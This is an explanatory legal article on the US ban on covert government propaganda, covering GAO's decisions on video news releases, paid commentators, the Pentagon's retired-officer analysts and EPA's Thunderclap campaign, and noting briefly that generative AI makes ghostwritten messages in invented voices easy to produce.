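# AI-made government persuasion and the laws against covert propaganda

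## What does the American ban on covert government propaganda forbid?

Congress bars federal agencies from spending money on covert propaganda, which in American law means material that an agency makes or pays for while hiding its role from the people it wants to reach. The ban is a single sentence in the laws that fund the government each year. Lawyers call it the publicity or propaganda rider, a rider being a clause that attaches a condition to a spending bill. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of Congress, has interpreted this sentence over decades, and its opinions make up much of the law on the subject.

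The ban leaves American agencies wide room to argue openly for government policies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Congress with Appropriated Funds* (2015), they may send the public messages reasonably connected to their official duties, so long as the messages are not puffery, secret in origin or purely partisan. In 2010, GAO cleared a health department website that argued for the administration's health-care reform while the bill was before Congress.

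An agency that speaks through someone else without disclosing it differs from one that speaks openly, because it takes two things away from its audience. First, people lose the chance to discount the source. Readers who think a local columnist wrote an article praising a ministry cannot allow for the ministry's interest, as they could if they knew the ministry wrote it. The error grows with the number of supposed authors, since letters from five residents look like five separate judgements even if one press office wrote them all. Second, people lose the chance to hold anyone to account. Voters cannot punish a campaign, and legislators cannot question its budget, if they do not know that the government is running it.

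One objection is that passing on a true and useful message through a trusted neighbour does no harm, and that some people will take health advice from a neighbour that they would refuse from Washington. This has some force where anyone can check the facts, but most political messages can't be checked so easily, and an agency that hides its name decides for itself which of its claims should escape suspicion. GAO's lawyers take the stricter view. In *Environmental Protection Agency--Application of Publicity or Propaganda and Anti-Lobbying Provisions* (2015), a decision about a social media campaign, they described the purpose of the ban as "to ensure that the government identifies itself as the source of its communications".

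Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, makes it easy for a government to present its message in someone else's voice. A large language model, the type of program behind chatbots, can write a letter to the editor in the voice of a retired nurse and then a thousand more in other voices. Deepfakes are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that look or sound like a real person, place or event. Attribution identifies the body behind a message, while an AI label discloses that software made or altered the content. A government video can carry either one without the other, and the American ban concerns attribution.

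### The rider and its wording

The current version of the ban is section 718 of the Financial Services and General Government Appropriations Act for fiscal 2026, which the U.S. Congress enacted on 3 February 2026. It forbids agencies to use federal money "directly or indirectly, including by private contractor, for publicity or propaganda purposes" inside the country, unless Congress has authorised that use beforehand.

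Congress has put such clauses in most of its spending laws since 1951 and has expanded the wording over time. The fiscal 2014 version mentioned contractors and indirect use, which the fiscal 2003 and 2004 versions did not. The addition probably settled a dispute about what the ban covered more than it broadened the ban, since GAO had already faulted agencies over material that outside consultants and subcontractors wrote for them.

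The rider covers money in "this or any other Act", so it binds the whole federal government, even though it sits in the bill that funds the Treasury and a group of smaller agencies. Justice Department lawyers pointed out in 2004 that the same restriction applies to the office funds of members of Congress. *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda*, a guide from Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, says the rider arguably also covers money from laws outside the yearly funding bills, such as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law of 2025. This matters because an agency that received a lot of money from such a law might otherwise claim that the rider does not apply to that money.

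The exception for spending that Congress has authorised is narrow. Agencies under investigation have cited laws that require them to inform the public. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on a statute that set up its education office and another that promotes online government. The health department had a stronger basis, a Medicare law that required it to "broadly disseminate information" about new drug benefits. GAO rejected both arguments because, in its view, a general duty to inform the public does not allow an agency to hide that it is the source.

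Because the rider is part of yearly spending laws, it has to be renewed to stay in force. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026 on stopgap funding, which President Trump had signed on 2 September, as Williams reported in *Trump signs bill funding the government through December* (2026). The text in the Congressional Record (2026) continues federal spending "under the authority and conditions" of the fiscal 2026 laws, and lists among them the Financial Services act that contains section 718. Senate Appropriations Committee staff read the stopgap the same way in *Division A*, their section-by-section summary. The fiscal 2026 wording therefore still applies.

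The stopgap governs until 11 December 2026, unless a full-year law replaces it sooner. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last five of its full-year bills only on 16 November. The main danger to the propaganda rider would be a new spending law that left it out. A funding gap matters less, because most of the money would stop along with the condition on it. In *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2017), its manual on federal spending, GAO warns that government-wide limits on agency lobbying "have gone in and out of congressional favor" and tells readers to check the current acts each time. The same advice applies to the propaganda rider, though Congress has renewed it far more consistently.

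### Self-praise, party politics and hidden authorship

Congress did not define "publicity" or "propaganda" in the rider. Read literally, the ban could stop an agency from issuing a flood warning. GAO has instead left agencies wide discretion to inform the public and applied the ban to three uses of money, listed in its 2005 decision on the Education Department: covert propaganda, purely partisan activities and self-aggrandising activities.

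The ban forbids agencies to spend money on self-aggrandisement, which is publicity that tends to stress the importance of the agency, its officials or the activity in question. GAO looks above all for an obvious purpose of puffery. The idea is nearly as old as the rider, since GAO still cites a 1952 ruling on it. Protect Democracy gives the example of a presidential advisory committee that hired a publicity expert, although its only legal function was to advise the President. Agencies may still promote the benefits of their policies. In 2015 GAO did not object to EPA posts about the benefits of a new clean water rule, because "engendering praise for the agency was not the goal".

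Purely partisan material is either completely political and unconnected to an agency's official duties, or aims to help a party or a candidate. The Education Department violated the ban on such material when it paid a contractor for a media analysis that evaluated whether the Bush administration and the Republican Party were committed to education. The definition is narrow, so a message with some real connection to an agency's work will seldom count as completely political, however much it helps the president's side.

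An agency cannot fix either of these faults by signing its name. A poster that glorifies a cabinet secretary is still self-aggrandising if it carries the department's seal. Whether a message is covert propaganda, by contrast, depends entirely on whether the agency identifies itself as the source.

Investigations into covert propaganda often involve two related rules that apply whether or not the agency hides its role. Section 715 of the fiscal 2026 act bars agencies from spending on material "designed to support or defeat legislation pending before the Congress". GAO finds a breach when an agency clearly appeals to the public to contact members of Congress about a pending bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Public Relations and Propaganda* explains that a separate, permanent statute stops agencies from using appropriated money to hire publicity experts.

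### How GAO tests for a hidden source

GAO does not publish a checklist for covert propaganda, but its decisions turn on three questions:

1. Did the agency use federal money, including staff time, to make the message or to have someone else make it?
2. Whom did the agency ultimately want the message to reach?
3. Could those people tell that the agency was behind it?

An agency can break the ban by spending very little. EPA told GAO in 2015 that it paid staff for the time they spent on social media posts but did not track that time by project. GAO still found a breach and told the agency to work out the cost. According to Protect Democracy, GAO has advised agencies, in enforcing similar spending limits, that there is no minimum amount, so a single dollar or a retweet counts. The agency's link to the message matters more than the amount spent. GAO found nothing wrong when a government contractor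 wrote opinion pieces on health policy that the agency had not procured and his contract did not cover. It did find covert propaganda when the Education Department contracted for favourable comment on its school reform law, although the commentator sincerely believed in the law.

Whether a message counts as covert propaganda depends mostly on its audience. GAO separates the target audience, the people a message is ultimately for, from the conduit, the person, outlet or system that passes it on. When a newspaper editor prints an editorial from an agency's press office, the editor is a conduit and the readers are the target audience. Parts of the same package can have different target audiences. The health department once sent television stations raw video clips, summary cards and finished news stories about Medicare. GAO objected only to the finished stories, because they were for viewers,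 who did not know where they came from, while the clips and cards were for the stations, which did.

GAO's lawyers identify the target audience from the form of the message and the agency's conduct. Text that an outlet or supporter can pass on verbatim suggests that the message is meant for people beyond its first recipients, as do requests to share it. EPA argued that the ban did not cover what other people did with its message after it was first sent, because that involved no federal money. GAO rejected this argument because EPA had designed the message to be passed on.

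The agency must also disclose its role to the target audience, and it is not enough that the conduit knew. GAO does not require proof that the agency intended to deceive, because it counts a "failure to disclose" as well as active concealment. It looks at what readers can see for themselves. In 2015 GAO accepted a prewritten tweet that ended with EPA's account name. It did not accept a message that supporters posted as their own, which referred to EPA in the third person and linked to the agency's website. Mentioning an agency does not identify it as the author, and a sentence in which a citizen professes support for the agency strongly suggests that the citizen wrote it.

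Suppose the Department of Transportation wants public support for a new rule on truck brakes. Its press office writes a short speech in the voice of a truck driver, and a real driver who likes the rule records it and posts the video under his own name, without pay. Federal money paid for the script through the staff's salaries. The driver knows who wrote it, but the target audience is his followers, and they see a driver giving his own opinion. On GAO's reasoning, the department has broken the ban, even if everything the script says about brakes is accurate and the driver means all of it. The department would have complied if the video had clearly shown that it wrote the script.

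A message whose source is hidden can violate the ban even if it is accurate and neutral in tone. GAO's *Video News Releases* (2005), published testimony to Congress, says that an agency cannot defend such a message by showing that its contents are unobjectionable. In the Medicare case, GAO accepted that the stories were not editorials but still ruled against the department because "explicit advocacy is not necessary to find a violation". It also made clear that the content of the stories would have been lawful if viewers had known the source.

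GAO thought the Medicare stories had notable omissions and weaknesses, but it did not base its finding on them. An agency that signs a slanted or misleading message does not commit covert propaganda, so the ban offers no protection against open falsehoods. But this rule also means that GAO's lawyers don't have to decide what is true in a live political dispute, which would soon lose them their reputation for neutrality.

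### The 2005 rule on ready-made news

The Medicare stories were what public relations firms call video news releases, packages of footage and text that stations can use as they like. Many include a prepackaged news story, a finished report that looks like the station's own. A hired narrator plays the reporter, and the package includes a script for the news anchor to introduce the item. The format gives local stations with small budgets a free report and the agency favourable coverage.

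The executive branch did not accept GAO's ruling. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose legal opinions bind executive agencies, concluded in *Expenditure of Appropriated Funds for Informational Video News Releases* (2004) that the Medicare videos were informational and did not break the rider. Congress responded in 2005 with section 6076 of Public Law 109-13, an emergency spending act for defence and tsunami relief. Unless existing law authorises otherwise, an executive agency may spend federal money on producing a prepackaged news story for broadcast or distribution inside the country only if the story carries "a clear notification within the text or audio" that the agency prepared or funded it. The Justice Department's editors now mark the 2004 opinion as superseded.

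The 2005 rule is easier to apply than the rider because Congress required the notice to appear inside the story itself. Nobody has to decide whether the story is propaganda, whether it informs or persuades, or who its target audience is. A notice in a cover letter to the station is not enough. The rule covers agencies that pay for stories as well as those that write them.

The rule is narrower, though, because it binds only executive agencies and covers only prepackaged news stories, a phrase that Congress left undefined. Its references to text and distribution suggest that a ready-made written article would plausibly count, as a television report would. An opinion piece, a run of social media posts or an invented citizen's testimonial would not obviously count as a news story, so anyone objecting to those has to rely on the rider and on GAO's reading of it. Congress repeated the rule almost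 word for word as section 731 of the fiscal 2026 Financial Services bill, in the text that the House passed in January 2026.

### How propaganda becomes unlawful spending

The penalty for covert propaganda comes from the Antideficiency Act, since neither the rider nor the 2005 rule has one of its own. This older law forbids federal officials to spend, or commit the government to spend, more than Congress has made available. Under the rider, Congress has made no money available for covert propaganda, so an agency that spends any amount on it breaks the Act, however much remains in its budget. GAO applied this reasoning to the Medicare stories in 2004 and to EPA in 2015.

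A violation can involve very little money. EPA had spent $64,610 on videos and graphics for its water campaign, but GAO did not think this money had paid for the offending parts. Their cost was mainly the time of the staff who wrote and posted the messages, and GAO asked the agency to calculate and report it. Software that drafts messages in seconds will lower such costs further, so it matters that the ban has no minimum amount and applies to cheap campaigns as well as expensive ones.

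On paper, the agency must immediately report the facts of a breach, and the action it has taken, to the President, Congress and the Comptroller General, who heads GAO. The officials responsible are subject to discipline, up to and including suspension without pay or removal from office. An official who knowingly and wilfully breaks the Act also commits a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, up to two years in prison, or both. Prosecutors have five years to bring a charge.

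## Which agencies broke the ban, and which were cleared?

GAO wrote in *Department of Defense* (2009) that it had "rarely found violations" of the ban, which it attributed to the wide discretion it gives agencies to explain and defend their policies. In 2004, before its ruling in *Office of National Drug Control Policy* (2005), GAO looked for covert propaganda four times and found it once. Most of the violations date from the Reagan years and George W. Bush's first term, and one later case involved social media in 2014.

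### Editorials and opinion pieces in the 1980s

President Reagan's budget for 1987 proposed to move the Small Business Administration (SBA) into the Commerce Department and end its finance and investment programmes. To win support for the proposal, SBA printed 120,000 copies of a question-and-answer pamphlet about its own future and wrote "suggested editorials" for newspapers to run as their own opinion. The editorial text began by saying that the proposal "deserves the support of the American taxpayer".

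GAO (1986) cleared the pamphlet but ruled against the editorials. The two made substantially the same points, so the ruling depended on whose opinion readers would think they were reading. GAO's lawyers associated ready-made editorials with lobbying campaigns in which public support "is made to appear greater than it actually is". They did not report that any newspaper had printed one, which suggests that writing and distributing them was enough to break the ban. SBA had also drafted letters to the editor with comparable content, but GAO did not extend its finding to them. It gave no reason and did not record who would have signed them.

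The State Department went further, apparently concealing its role from a newspaper as well as from its readers. In 1983 the department set up an Office of Public Diplomacy to build support for the administration's policy in Central America, where the United States backed rebels against Nicaragua's left-wing government. On 11 March 1985 the Wall Street Journal ran an opinion piece by John Guilmartin on Nicaragua's military build-up. The paper described him as an adjunct professor of history at Rice University and a former air force officer. He was also a paid consultant to the office, whose staff had worked on the piece with him.

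Two days later the office sent the White House communications director a memo listing the article as one of five "white propaganda" operations. "Officially, this office had no role in its preparation," its staff wrote. The list also included two opinion pieces that a consultant was writing for Nicaraguan opposition leaders to sign, one for the Washington Post and one for the New York Times. The office was also using what it called a "cut-out" to arrange an opposition leader's visits to news organisations, apparently to hide the government's role.

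GAO (1987) found that both the articles and the visits were covert propaganda. Its finding on the visits shows that an agency can break the ban without writing anything, if it hides that it set up the event. The case was unusually easy to prove because the office had boasted of its work in a memo, which the State Department had classified as confidential and released only after GAO asked. Even so, GAO could not work out what the operations had cost, because the office had not kept them separate from its routine work.

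### Government stories on the television news

Contractors produced the Medicare stories that led to the 2005 rule on ready-made news. The health department hired a public relations firm, Ketchum, which hired a video producer, Home Front Communications. Home Front wrote the scripts, and officials edited and approved them. Karen Ryan, a contractor, narrated the English versions. She explained the new drug benefit like a correspondent and signed off with "In Washington, I'm Karen Ryan reporting." A man presented as Alberto Garcia did the same in Spanish.

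The Medicare agency's own list, reported in GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2004), shows that 40 stations in 33 markets aired at least part of the material in three weeks. At least one, WBRZ in Baton Rouge, ran a whole story, including the introduction the government had written for its anchor, and transcripts suggest that two more may have done so. Some newsrooms later said they had misread the label or taken the story for independent reporting from CNN's news service. The agency's defence depended on the stations knowing the source, and it seems that not all of them did.

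Medicare officials also compared the stories to press releases. GAO replied that a press release gives reporters material for their own stories, whereas these were finished stories with hired reporters in them. GAO also rejected an argument that EPA would make a decade later. Although stations were free to cut or rewrite the stories, the agency had designed them to be broadcast unchanged.

The practice goes back at least to the Democratic administration of Bill Clinton, which in 1999 distributed two similar stories that ended with "Lovell Brigham, reporting." GAO's lawyers noted that the same principles would have applied to those stories if someone had brought them to GAO's attention in time.

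The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel disagreed with the Medicare ruling, but GAO followed it in the next case, which concerned the Office of National Drug Control Policy. That office, which runs government campaigns against drug use, had done the same thing on a larger scale. Between fiscal 2002 and 2004 it distributed seven finished stories, many of them about teenagers and marijuana, which reached more than 22 million households on nearly 300 stations. The office reported that five of the stories cost $154,398 in all. If the other two cost as much on average, it paid about a cent per household.

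The Office of National Drug Control Policy had a better legal argument than Medicare's. A 1998 law told the office to run an anti-drug media campaign and let it spend money on "news media outreach", and the propaganda ban makes an exception for spending that Congress has authorised. GAO accepted that the law allowed the office to produce news stories and use them to try to change attitudes, but found nothing in that phrase that allowed it to do so covertly. Congress had also put the propaganda ban in the same 1998 act, so it presumably wanted the office to run the campaign and obey the ban. The office could easily have done both by naming itself in the stories.

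GAO's lawyers added in a footnote that this was not a case in which stations had cut out a disclosure the agency had included. They did not say how they would rule in such a case.

The Education Department used the formula to promote the No Child Left Behind Act, President Bush's school reform law. Its video again ended with Karen Ryan reporting from Washington, and GAO ruled against it in September 2005 (Education Week, 2005). The Los Angeles Times' *GAO Faults Faked Reports* put the cost at $135,272.

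### Commentators with government contracts

At the same time, GAO issued a second ruling against the Education Department over its deal with Armstrong Williams, a syndicated columnist and broadcaster. Williams had approached the Education Secretary in March 2003 and offered to work for less than his usual fee because he believed in the law. The department told Ketchum to hire his company for a campaign aimed at minority audiences.

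The work included television and radio advertisements, but the department's instruction that decided the case was that Ketchum "shall arrange for Mr. Williams to regularly comment on NCLB" (the No Child Left Behind Act). Williams was also to encourage the producers of another programme, on which he was a guest, to cover the law. His company had promised the department favourable commentary that would amount to "passive endorsements" from the outlets that carried it.

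Over the next year the company sent in monthly reports on its work. The department's inspector general counted 168 activities in them besides the advertisements, including speeches, interviews and a column that ran in 34 newspapers. The department paid the company $186,000 for its work. It never required Williams to tell his audiences about the arrangement, according to GAO's *Department of Education* (2005).

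The department answered that it had bought only the advertisements, since the contract did not list commentary as a deliverable and the invoices did not mention it. GAO's lawyers refused to disregard the contract's sentence about regular comment. They pointed out that the invoices were mostly for "professional services" and that the company had sold advertisements and commentary as one package at a reduced price. They had less evidence of what audiences heard. The department gave them the text of only one column, which contained no disclosure, and for the rest they relied on Williams's public admission that he had not regularly disclosed the deal, if he had disclosed it at all. They found nothing wrong with the advertisements they reviewed, which disclosed that the department had paid for them. In 2006 the department disputed the findings on both Williams and the video, and GAO stood by them.

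A commentator can hold a government contract without becoming a covert propagandist. On the day of the Williams ruling, GAO also cleared the health department's contract with Maggie Gallagher, a writer on marriage. According to press reports that GAO looked into, she had publicly praised President Bush's Healthy Marriage Initiative many times after signing the contract. But the services listed in GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* (2005) were brochures, a presentation to managers and an article that an assistant secretary signed. Gallagher ghostwrote the article, but it carried the official's name, so readers knew that the government was speaking.

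GAO drew the same distinction in the case of Jonathan Gruber, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2009 the health department gave him contracts worth $95,000 and $297,600 to estimate the cost and coverage of various health-reform proposals. During the reform debate, he wrote opinion pieces for the New York Times and the Boston Globe and testified twice before a Senate committee, purportedly without disclosing the contracts. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* (2010) found nothing in the contracts that called for public statements. The department told GAO it had no involvement in what he wrote, and Gruber said he had acted on his own. An informal request would have been hard to detect this way, but there was no sign of one.

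To a newspaper reader, Gruber and Williams were in similar positions. Each wrote about a policy in which the government had an interest, and each had government money that the reader might well not know about. The ban protected only Williams's readers, because it governs how agencies spend their money and lets contractors decide what to disclose about themselves.

In the same decision, GAO cleared three television advertisements, costing about $3.3 million, in which the actor Andy Griffith promoted the new health law. GAO thought two of them overstated a benefit but found them lawful because they identified Medicare as the source and had a real connection to the department's duties. In a later decision, GAO cleared the Medicare agency's contracts for communication services because the work the agency had ordered did not require anyone to produce prohibited propaganda.

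### The Pentagon's retired officers

EPA would later rely on a clearance involving retired military officers who worked as media analysts. From 2002 to 2008 the Pentagon cultivated these officers as a way to reach the public. It held monthly and sometimes weekly conference calls for them, and at least 16 round-table meetings with senior officials. It gave them talking points and arranged four trips to Iraq and five to Guantánamo Bay. Staff timed some calls to come before the evening news, and in internal messages they called the officers "surrogates" and "message force multipliers". The Pentagon also paid a contractor $1.8 million over three years to report on media coverage, including what the officers said.

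The New York Times exposed the programme's links with military contractors in April 2008, and Congress ordered GAO to give a legal opinion. GAO had no doubt that the Pentagon had tried to win favour for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan through the officers. But it cleared the Pentagon because the officers had no contracts for positive commentary and the Pentagon had not paid them to deliver a text. The Pentagon had also not hidden the programme, which the New York Times had described in 2006. Its only restriction was that the officers should not name particular officials as their sources.

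This ruling is harder to defend than the others. Diane Farsetta objected on the website PR Watch that Pentagon staff had helped officers draft opinion columns and had given them feedback on their media appearances. If so, some of those columns may have come close to SBA's 1986 editorials. The point about public knowledge is weak too. Even after a newspaper article in 2006, someone watching a former general on the evening news had no way of telling which of his remarks came from a Pentagon briefing. The DoD Inspector General later re-examined the programme but did not revisit the propaganda question because GAO had already answered it.

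### EPA's Thunderclap campaign

In 2014 EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers proposed a rule to define which streams and wetlands the Clean Water Act protects. In the House, 231 members asked EPA to withdraw it. While the public could still comment on the draft, EPA started a campaign on Thunderclap, a website that posted the same message from many people's social media accounts at once.

The organiser of a Thunderclap campaign wrote a message of up to 117 characters and set a target number of supporters. If enough people signed up, the site posted the message from all their accounts on Facebook, Twitter or Tumblr. It used the organiser's wording unless a supporter had changed it when joining. EPA set a target of 500 supporters. It advertised the campaign on its blog and social media accounts, and the sign-up page showed the agency's name and profile picture.

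EPA wrote the message in the first person. It began "Clean water is important to me" and continued "I support EPA's efforts to protect it", citing the account holder's health, family and community. It linked to EPA's page on the proposed rule. Thunderclap posted the message on 980 accounts at 2 p.m. on 29 September 2014.

Thunderclap estimated that the message had potentially reached about 1.8 million people. The estimate is based on the supporters' friends and followers, about 1,800 per account, so it is closer to an upper limit than to a count of readers. GAO's lawyers sometimes wrote as if all of those people had seen the message, but their reasoning doesn't depend on the number.

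The 980 supporters who posted EPA's message knew the agency had written it, but their friends saw it as a friend's opinion. In *Environmental Protection Agency* (2015), GAO held that the friends were the target audience and the supporters were conduits, and pointed to EPA's own appeals to spread the word. EPA argued that the message mentioned the agency and that anyone could follow the link. GAO answered that neither told readers who had written the message. It contrasted the posts with retweets and shared Facebook posts, which generally show who wrote the original.

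EPA ran another campaign for the same rule, #DitchtheMyth, in which people posted its words from their own accounts, and GAO cleared that one. EPA used it to rebut claims about the rule that it considered false, such as that the Clean Water Act regulates groundwater. Next to each "myth" it put a correction and a link labelled "Tweet the truth", which opened a draft tweet that users could edit or post unchanged. EPA ended each draft with "@EPAWater", the name of one of its Twitter accounts, and put its logo on the accompanying graphics. GAO agreed with EPA that readers could tell from the account name where the information came from.

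The voice was different as well. "The proposed rule specifically excludes groundwater" sounds like an agency, so an agency's byline fits it. The same byline probably would not have made the Thunderclap message lawful, since a reader might well have taken "@EPAWater" at the end of a personal statement for a friendly mention of the agency. GAO did not have to decide this. The message also had little room for a byline, as it was already 113 characters long without its link.

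In a third campaign, #CleanWaterRules, EPA supplied the slogan and asked people to post photographs of themselves with a sign and their own reason for caring about clean water. GAO cleared EPA's own posts under this slogan of self-praise. Lubbers (2015), in *GAO Finds EPA Actions in WOTUS Rulemaking to Violate Anti-Propaganda and Anti-Lobbying*, saw a tension here, because an agency that openly identifies itself as the source of a message runs more risk of seeming to praise itself. The risk looks small in practice, because GAO has been lenient about self-praise. In 2005, it did not object when the drug-policy office repeatedly called its director the "Drug Czar".

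### EPA's legal reply

EPA (2016) rejected the ruling in a letter to the head of GAO, with identical reports to the President and Congress. It mainly argued that the supporters were not conduits, because they could "reject, customize or formally adopt" what EPA offered them. To take part, EPA said, a person had to see an appeal, go to the campaign page, choose to join, read a draft that the site encouraged people to edit, and then authorise the post. Supporters could change everything except the link, so all 980 could have rewritten the message to say anything.

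GAO had already held in 2004 that the stations' freedom to edit the Medicare stories made no difference. EPA, like Medicare, had designed its message to go out unchanged. GAO could not be certain of every variation supporters posted and confined its ruling to the wording on the campaign page. The finding therefore rests on the posts that went out as EPA wrote them. These were probably the majority, since people tend to leave a ready-made draft alone, but neither EPA nor GAO gave a number.

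The argument that supporters adopted the message is stronger. A person who posts "I support" under their own name vouches for the message in a way that a station airing a prepackaged report does not. People also often sign petitions that someone else drafted, and nobody calls their signatures fake. GAO accepted that supporters might have adopted the message, but held that this did not change what their friends knew. The petition comparison supports GAO's position, because anyone who reads a petition can see that many people signed the same text, whereas each Thunderclap post looked like one friend's remark.

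EPA had a better argument based on the case of the retired officers. GAO had cleared the Pentagon in that case because the Pentagon had neither concealed its role nor paid for commentary. EPA had publicly advertised its campaign and paid none of its supporters, and GAO itself had found that EPA's name was visible on the campaign page. EPA concluded that GAO had used "two entirely different analytical frameworks that cannot be reconciled".

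GAO had answered in the 2015 decision that the Pentagon had not engaged the officers to deliver a particular message, while EPA had written one and looked for people to deliver it. The standard in the 2009 decision covers both communications that an agency funds and contracts with others to speak for it, and in either case the communication itself must identify the agency. The absence of contracts with the officers addressed only the part of the standard about contracts. EPA had paid its staff to write a message, so the part about funded communications applied whether or not anyone paid the supporters.

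EPA has a stronger argument on concealment. GAO counted it in the Pentagon's favour that the public knew about the programme, but it gave EPA no credit for the publicity around Thunderclap and asked instead what each reader could see. If it had asked the same about television viewers in 2009, the Pentagon would have looked much worse. The two decisions can be reconciled because the officers put the Pentagon's points in their own words. Agencies can follow a rule based on that distinction, but it favours a department with the money and access to cultivate commentators over a press office that wrote two sentences about clean water.

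EPA also denied misspending any money. It said it had paid only to reach the 980 supporters, to whom it had identified itself, and that they had posted the message "on their own time and at their own expense". With fewer than 500 supporters, the message would not have gone out. But EPA staff on federal salaries had written both the message and the page around it. EPA's argument would also have cleared the agencies that lost in 1986 and 2004. Any newspaper that used SBA's editorials would have printed them at its own expense, and each television station decided whether to air the Medicare stories.

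The letter is more persuasive on GAO's separate finding that an EPA blog post broke the lobbying rule because it linked to the web pages of two environmental groups that urged readers to contact Congress. EPA objected that outside pages change without notice, so an official could link to a harmless page and be in breach later that day. Lubbers concluded that agencies would be well advised not to link to advocacy groups at all.

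### What separates the violations from the cleared cases

In each violation, the agency spoke through its own staff or people it paid, or secretly arranged for others to speak, and nothing the audience received showed the agency's role. In the cleared cases, either the agency was not behind the message or its role was disclosed. The government had not paid Gruber for the opinions he gave, and the #DitchtheMyth tweets included EPA's name.

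A disclosure also has to reach the audience. The Medicare agency's label stopped at the stations, and EPA's name stopped at the sign-up page.

Neither payment nor sincere belief made a difference to whether an agency broke the ban. Williams took money, while the newspapers that received SBA's editorials apparently did not. Williams and the Thunderclap supporters believed what they were saying, while the hired narrators read a script. A first-person voice also does not break the ban on its own. During the government shutdown of October 2025, SBA required its staff to use an automatic reply that began "I am out of office" and blamed Senate Democrats. The replies came from a government email system, so recipients could see which agency was behind them. Common Cause (2025), a campaign group, asked GAO to investigate, but it complained of party politics rather than covert propaganda.

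An agency that wants to influence the public without being named is therefore safer briefing sympathetic speakers than writing for them. Much ordinary press work falls between the two, such as talking points that a speaker repeats nearly word for word or a draft that a supporter rewrites. GAO set aside the customised Thunderclap posts in 2015 without deciding how much a person must change an agency's words before they become the person's own.

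## Who enforces the ban, and does anyone pay for breaking it?

GAO can rule that an agency has broken the ban, but it cannot fine the agency, discipline an official or get the money back. It publishes its opinion and tells the agency to report the breach. The agency then decides whether to discipline its own staff, and the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute anyone. Both are part of the executive branch, which does not consider itself bound by GAO's reading of the law.

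Congress could not simply give GAO the power to punish violations. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the Comptroller General may not exercise executive power, because Congress controls his removal from office. The Justice Department cites the same case to argue that GAO is part of the legislative branch and that agencies may therefore reject its legal advice. After a GAO finding, Congress can call officials to testify, cut a budget or change the law, as it did after the Medicare ruling.

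### The advocacy requirement

OLC has never denied that the rider forbids covert propaganda. In 1988 it advised that agencies may not try to shape opinion "through the undisclosed use of third parties", and it has endorsed GAO's limits on self-praise and purely partisan material. In 2004 it disagreed with GAO only on whether hiding the source was enough to break the ban. GAO held that it was, while OLC held that the message must also advocate something.

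The lawyers began with the word "propaganda", which old and recent dictionaries define as an organised effort to spread a view or win support for a cause. A plain account of a government programme does not fit that definition. They found the same idea in the debates of 1951, when Congress first passed the rider. One supporter objected to officials spending taxpayers' money "to influence public thinking". Others mocked government pamphlets about vagrant cats and about whether elephants could outwork machinery. Opponents worried that the rider might stop a pamphlet on raising children or a film on atomic energy, and the sponsors assured them that it would not affect legitimate information.

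OLC's lawyers also relied on GAO's own record. In 1978, 1986 and 1987 GAO had ruled against agencies for unsigned material that argued for, respectively, a proposed consumer protection agency, the plan for SBA and the administration's policy in Central America. In the two later cases GAO had described the material as both misleading about its origin and propaganda in the ordinary sense. OLC accused GAO of dropping the requirement that material be propaganda in that sense when it ruled on the Medicare stories. OLC had a point, since GAO had never before condemned material it did not regard as editorial.

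OLC's appeal to common practice is weaker, because an unlawful practice does not become lawful when many agencies follow it. OLC listed finished news stories from several agencies, including a report on smoking that the Centers for Disease Control distributed in 2000. The report ended with "this is Sarah Vetter reporting" and did not name the agency as its source. OLC also quoted a Senate committee that in 1994 welcomed government videos about choosing a safe car, but nothing in the committee's words suggests that the senators had considered whether viewers would learn the source.

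Selective facts are also a problem for OLC's reading. Its lawyers assumed the Medicare stories were purely informational, although GAO thought them favourable and incomplete. Yet one dictionary they quoted includes spreading "selected information" to promote a cause in its definition of propaganda, and they conceded that officials can advocate a view by choosing which facts to present. Governments often persuade people this way. OLC left open how much advocacy it takes to break the ban, and suggested that the threshold "might well be lower" when an agency hides its role.

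GAO did not give way. The Comptroller General sent agencies a circular repeating that they must identify themselves to viewers, however unobjectionable the story.

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) replied in *Whether Appropriations May Be Used for Informational Video News Releases* (2005), a two-page memo to the general counsels of the executive branch. Steven Bradbury, who signed both the memo and OLC's 2004 opinion, reminded them that his office "provides authoritative interpretations of law for the Executive Branch" and referred them to the 2004 opinion instead of GAO's circular. He left each agency to check that its own videos did not cross from information into advocacy, so the agency that benefits from hiding its name also decides whether it has to disclose it.

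The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) wrote in 2004 that it could not condemn informational videos "without clearer instruction from Congress". Congress gave that instruction in its 2005 rule on prepackaged news, two months after Bradbury's memo, but it did not define propaganda, amend the rider or adopt GAO's test for other kinds of message. The 2004 opinion carries a note that Congress has superseded it, but Bradbury's memo does not. OLC still summarises the ban on its web page for the memo as not applying without advocacy. The advocacy requirement is therefore probably still the executive branch's position on everything except prepackaged news.

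If the Department of Agriculture paid a hundred popular cooking accounts to post accurate advice on canning vegetables safely, and none of them mentioned the department, GAO would very likely find covert propaganda. Under OLC's reading, the department could answer that it had advocated no point of view. The 2005 rule would not obviously apply, because a cooking tip is not a news story. This gap would matter more if the posts gave accurate but one-sided facts about a disputed farm bill, because the department's lawyers could still call them information.

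OLC's and GAO's readings give the same result when a message argues for a position. SBA's editorials and the commentary that the Education Department bought from Armstrong Williams took sides on a policy, and EPA's Thunderclap message explicitly declared support for the agency, so all of them would count as propaganda under either reading.

### EPA's refusal and the unused penalties

EPA could reject GAO's finding without OLC. Because it did not accept that there was a violation, it disciplined nobody, and GAO had no further step to take. The ruling did force the agency to defend its campaign in writing to the two branches that control its budget and its leadership.

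Criminal penalties are even less likely. Nobody is known to have been prosecuted for propaganda under the Antideficiency Act. An official who had followed advice from OLC or the agency's lawyers would have a good defence against a charge of breaking the Act wilfully. Any prosecutor would also work for the Justice Department, whose lawyers have told the executive branch that GAO's opinions do not bind it. The sums are often small too, and a jury might be reluctant to convict someone over the hour or two of salary it took to write a social media post.

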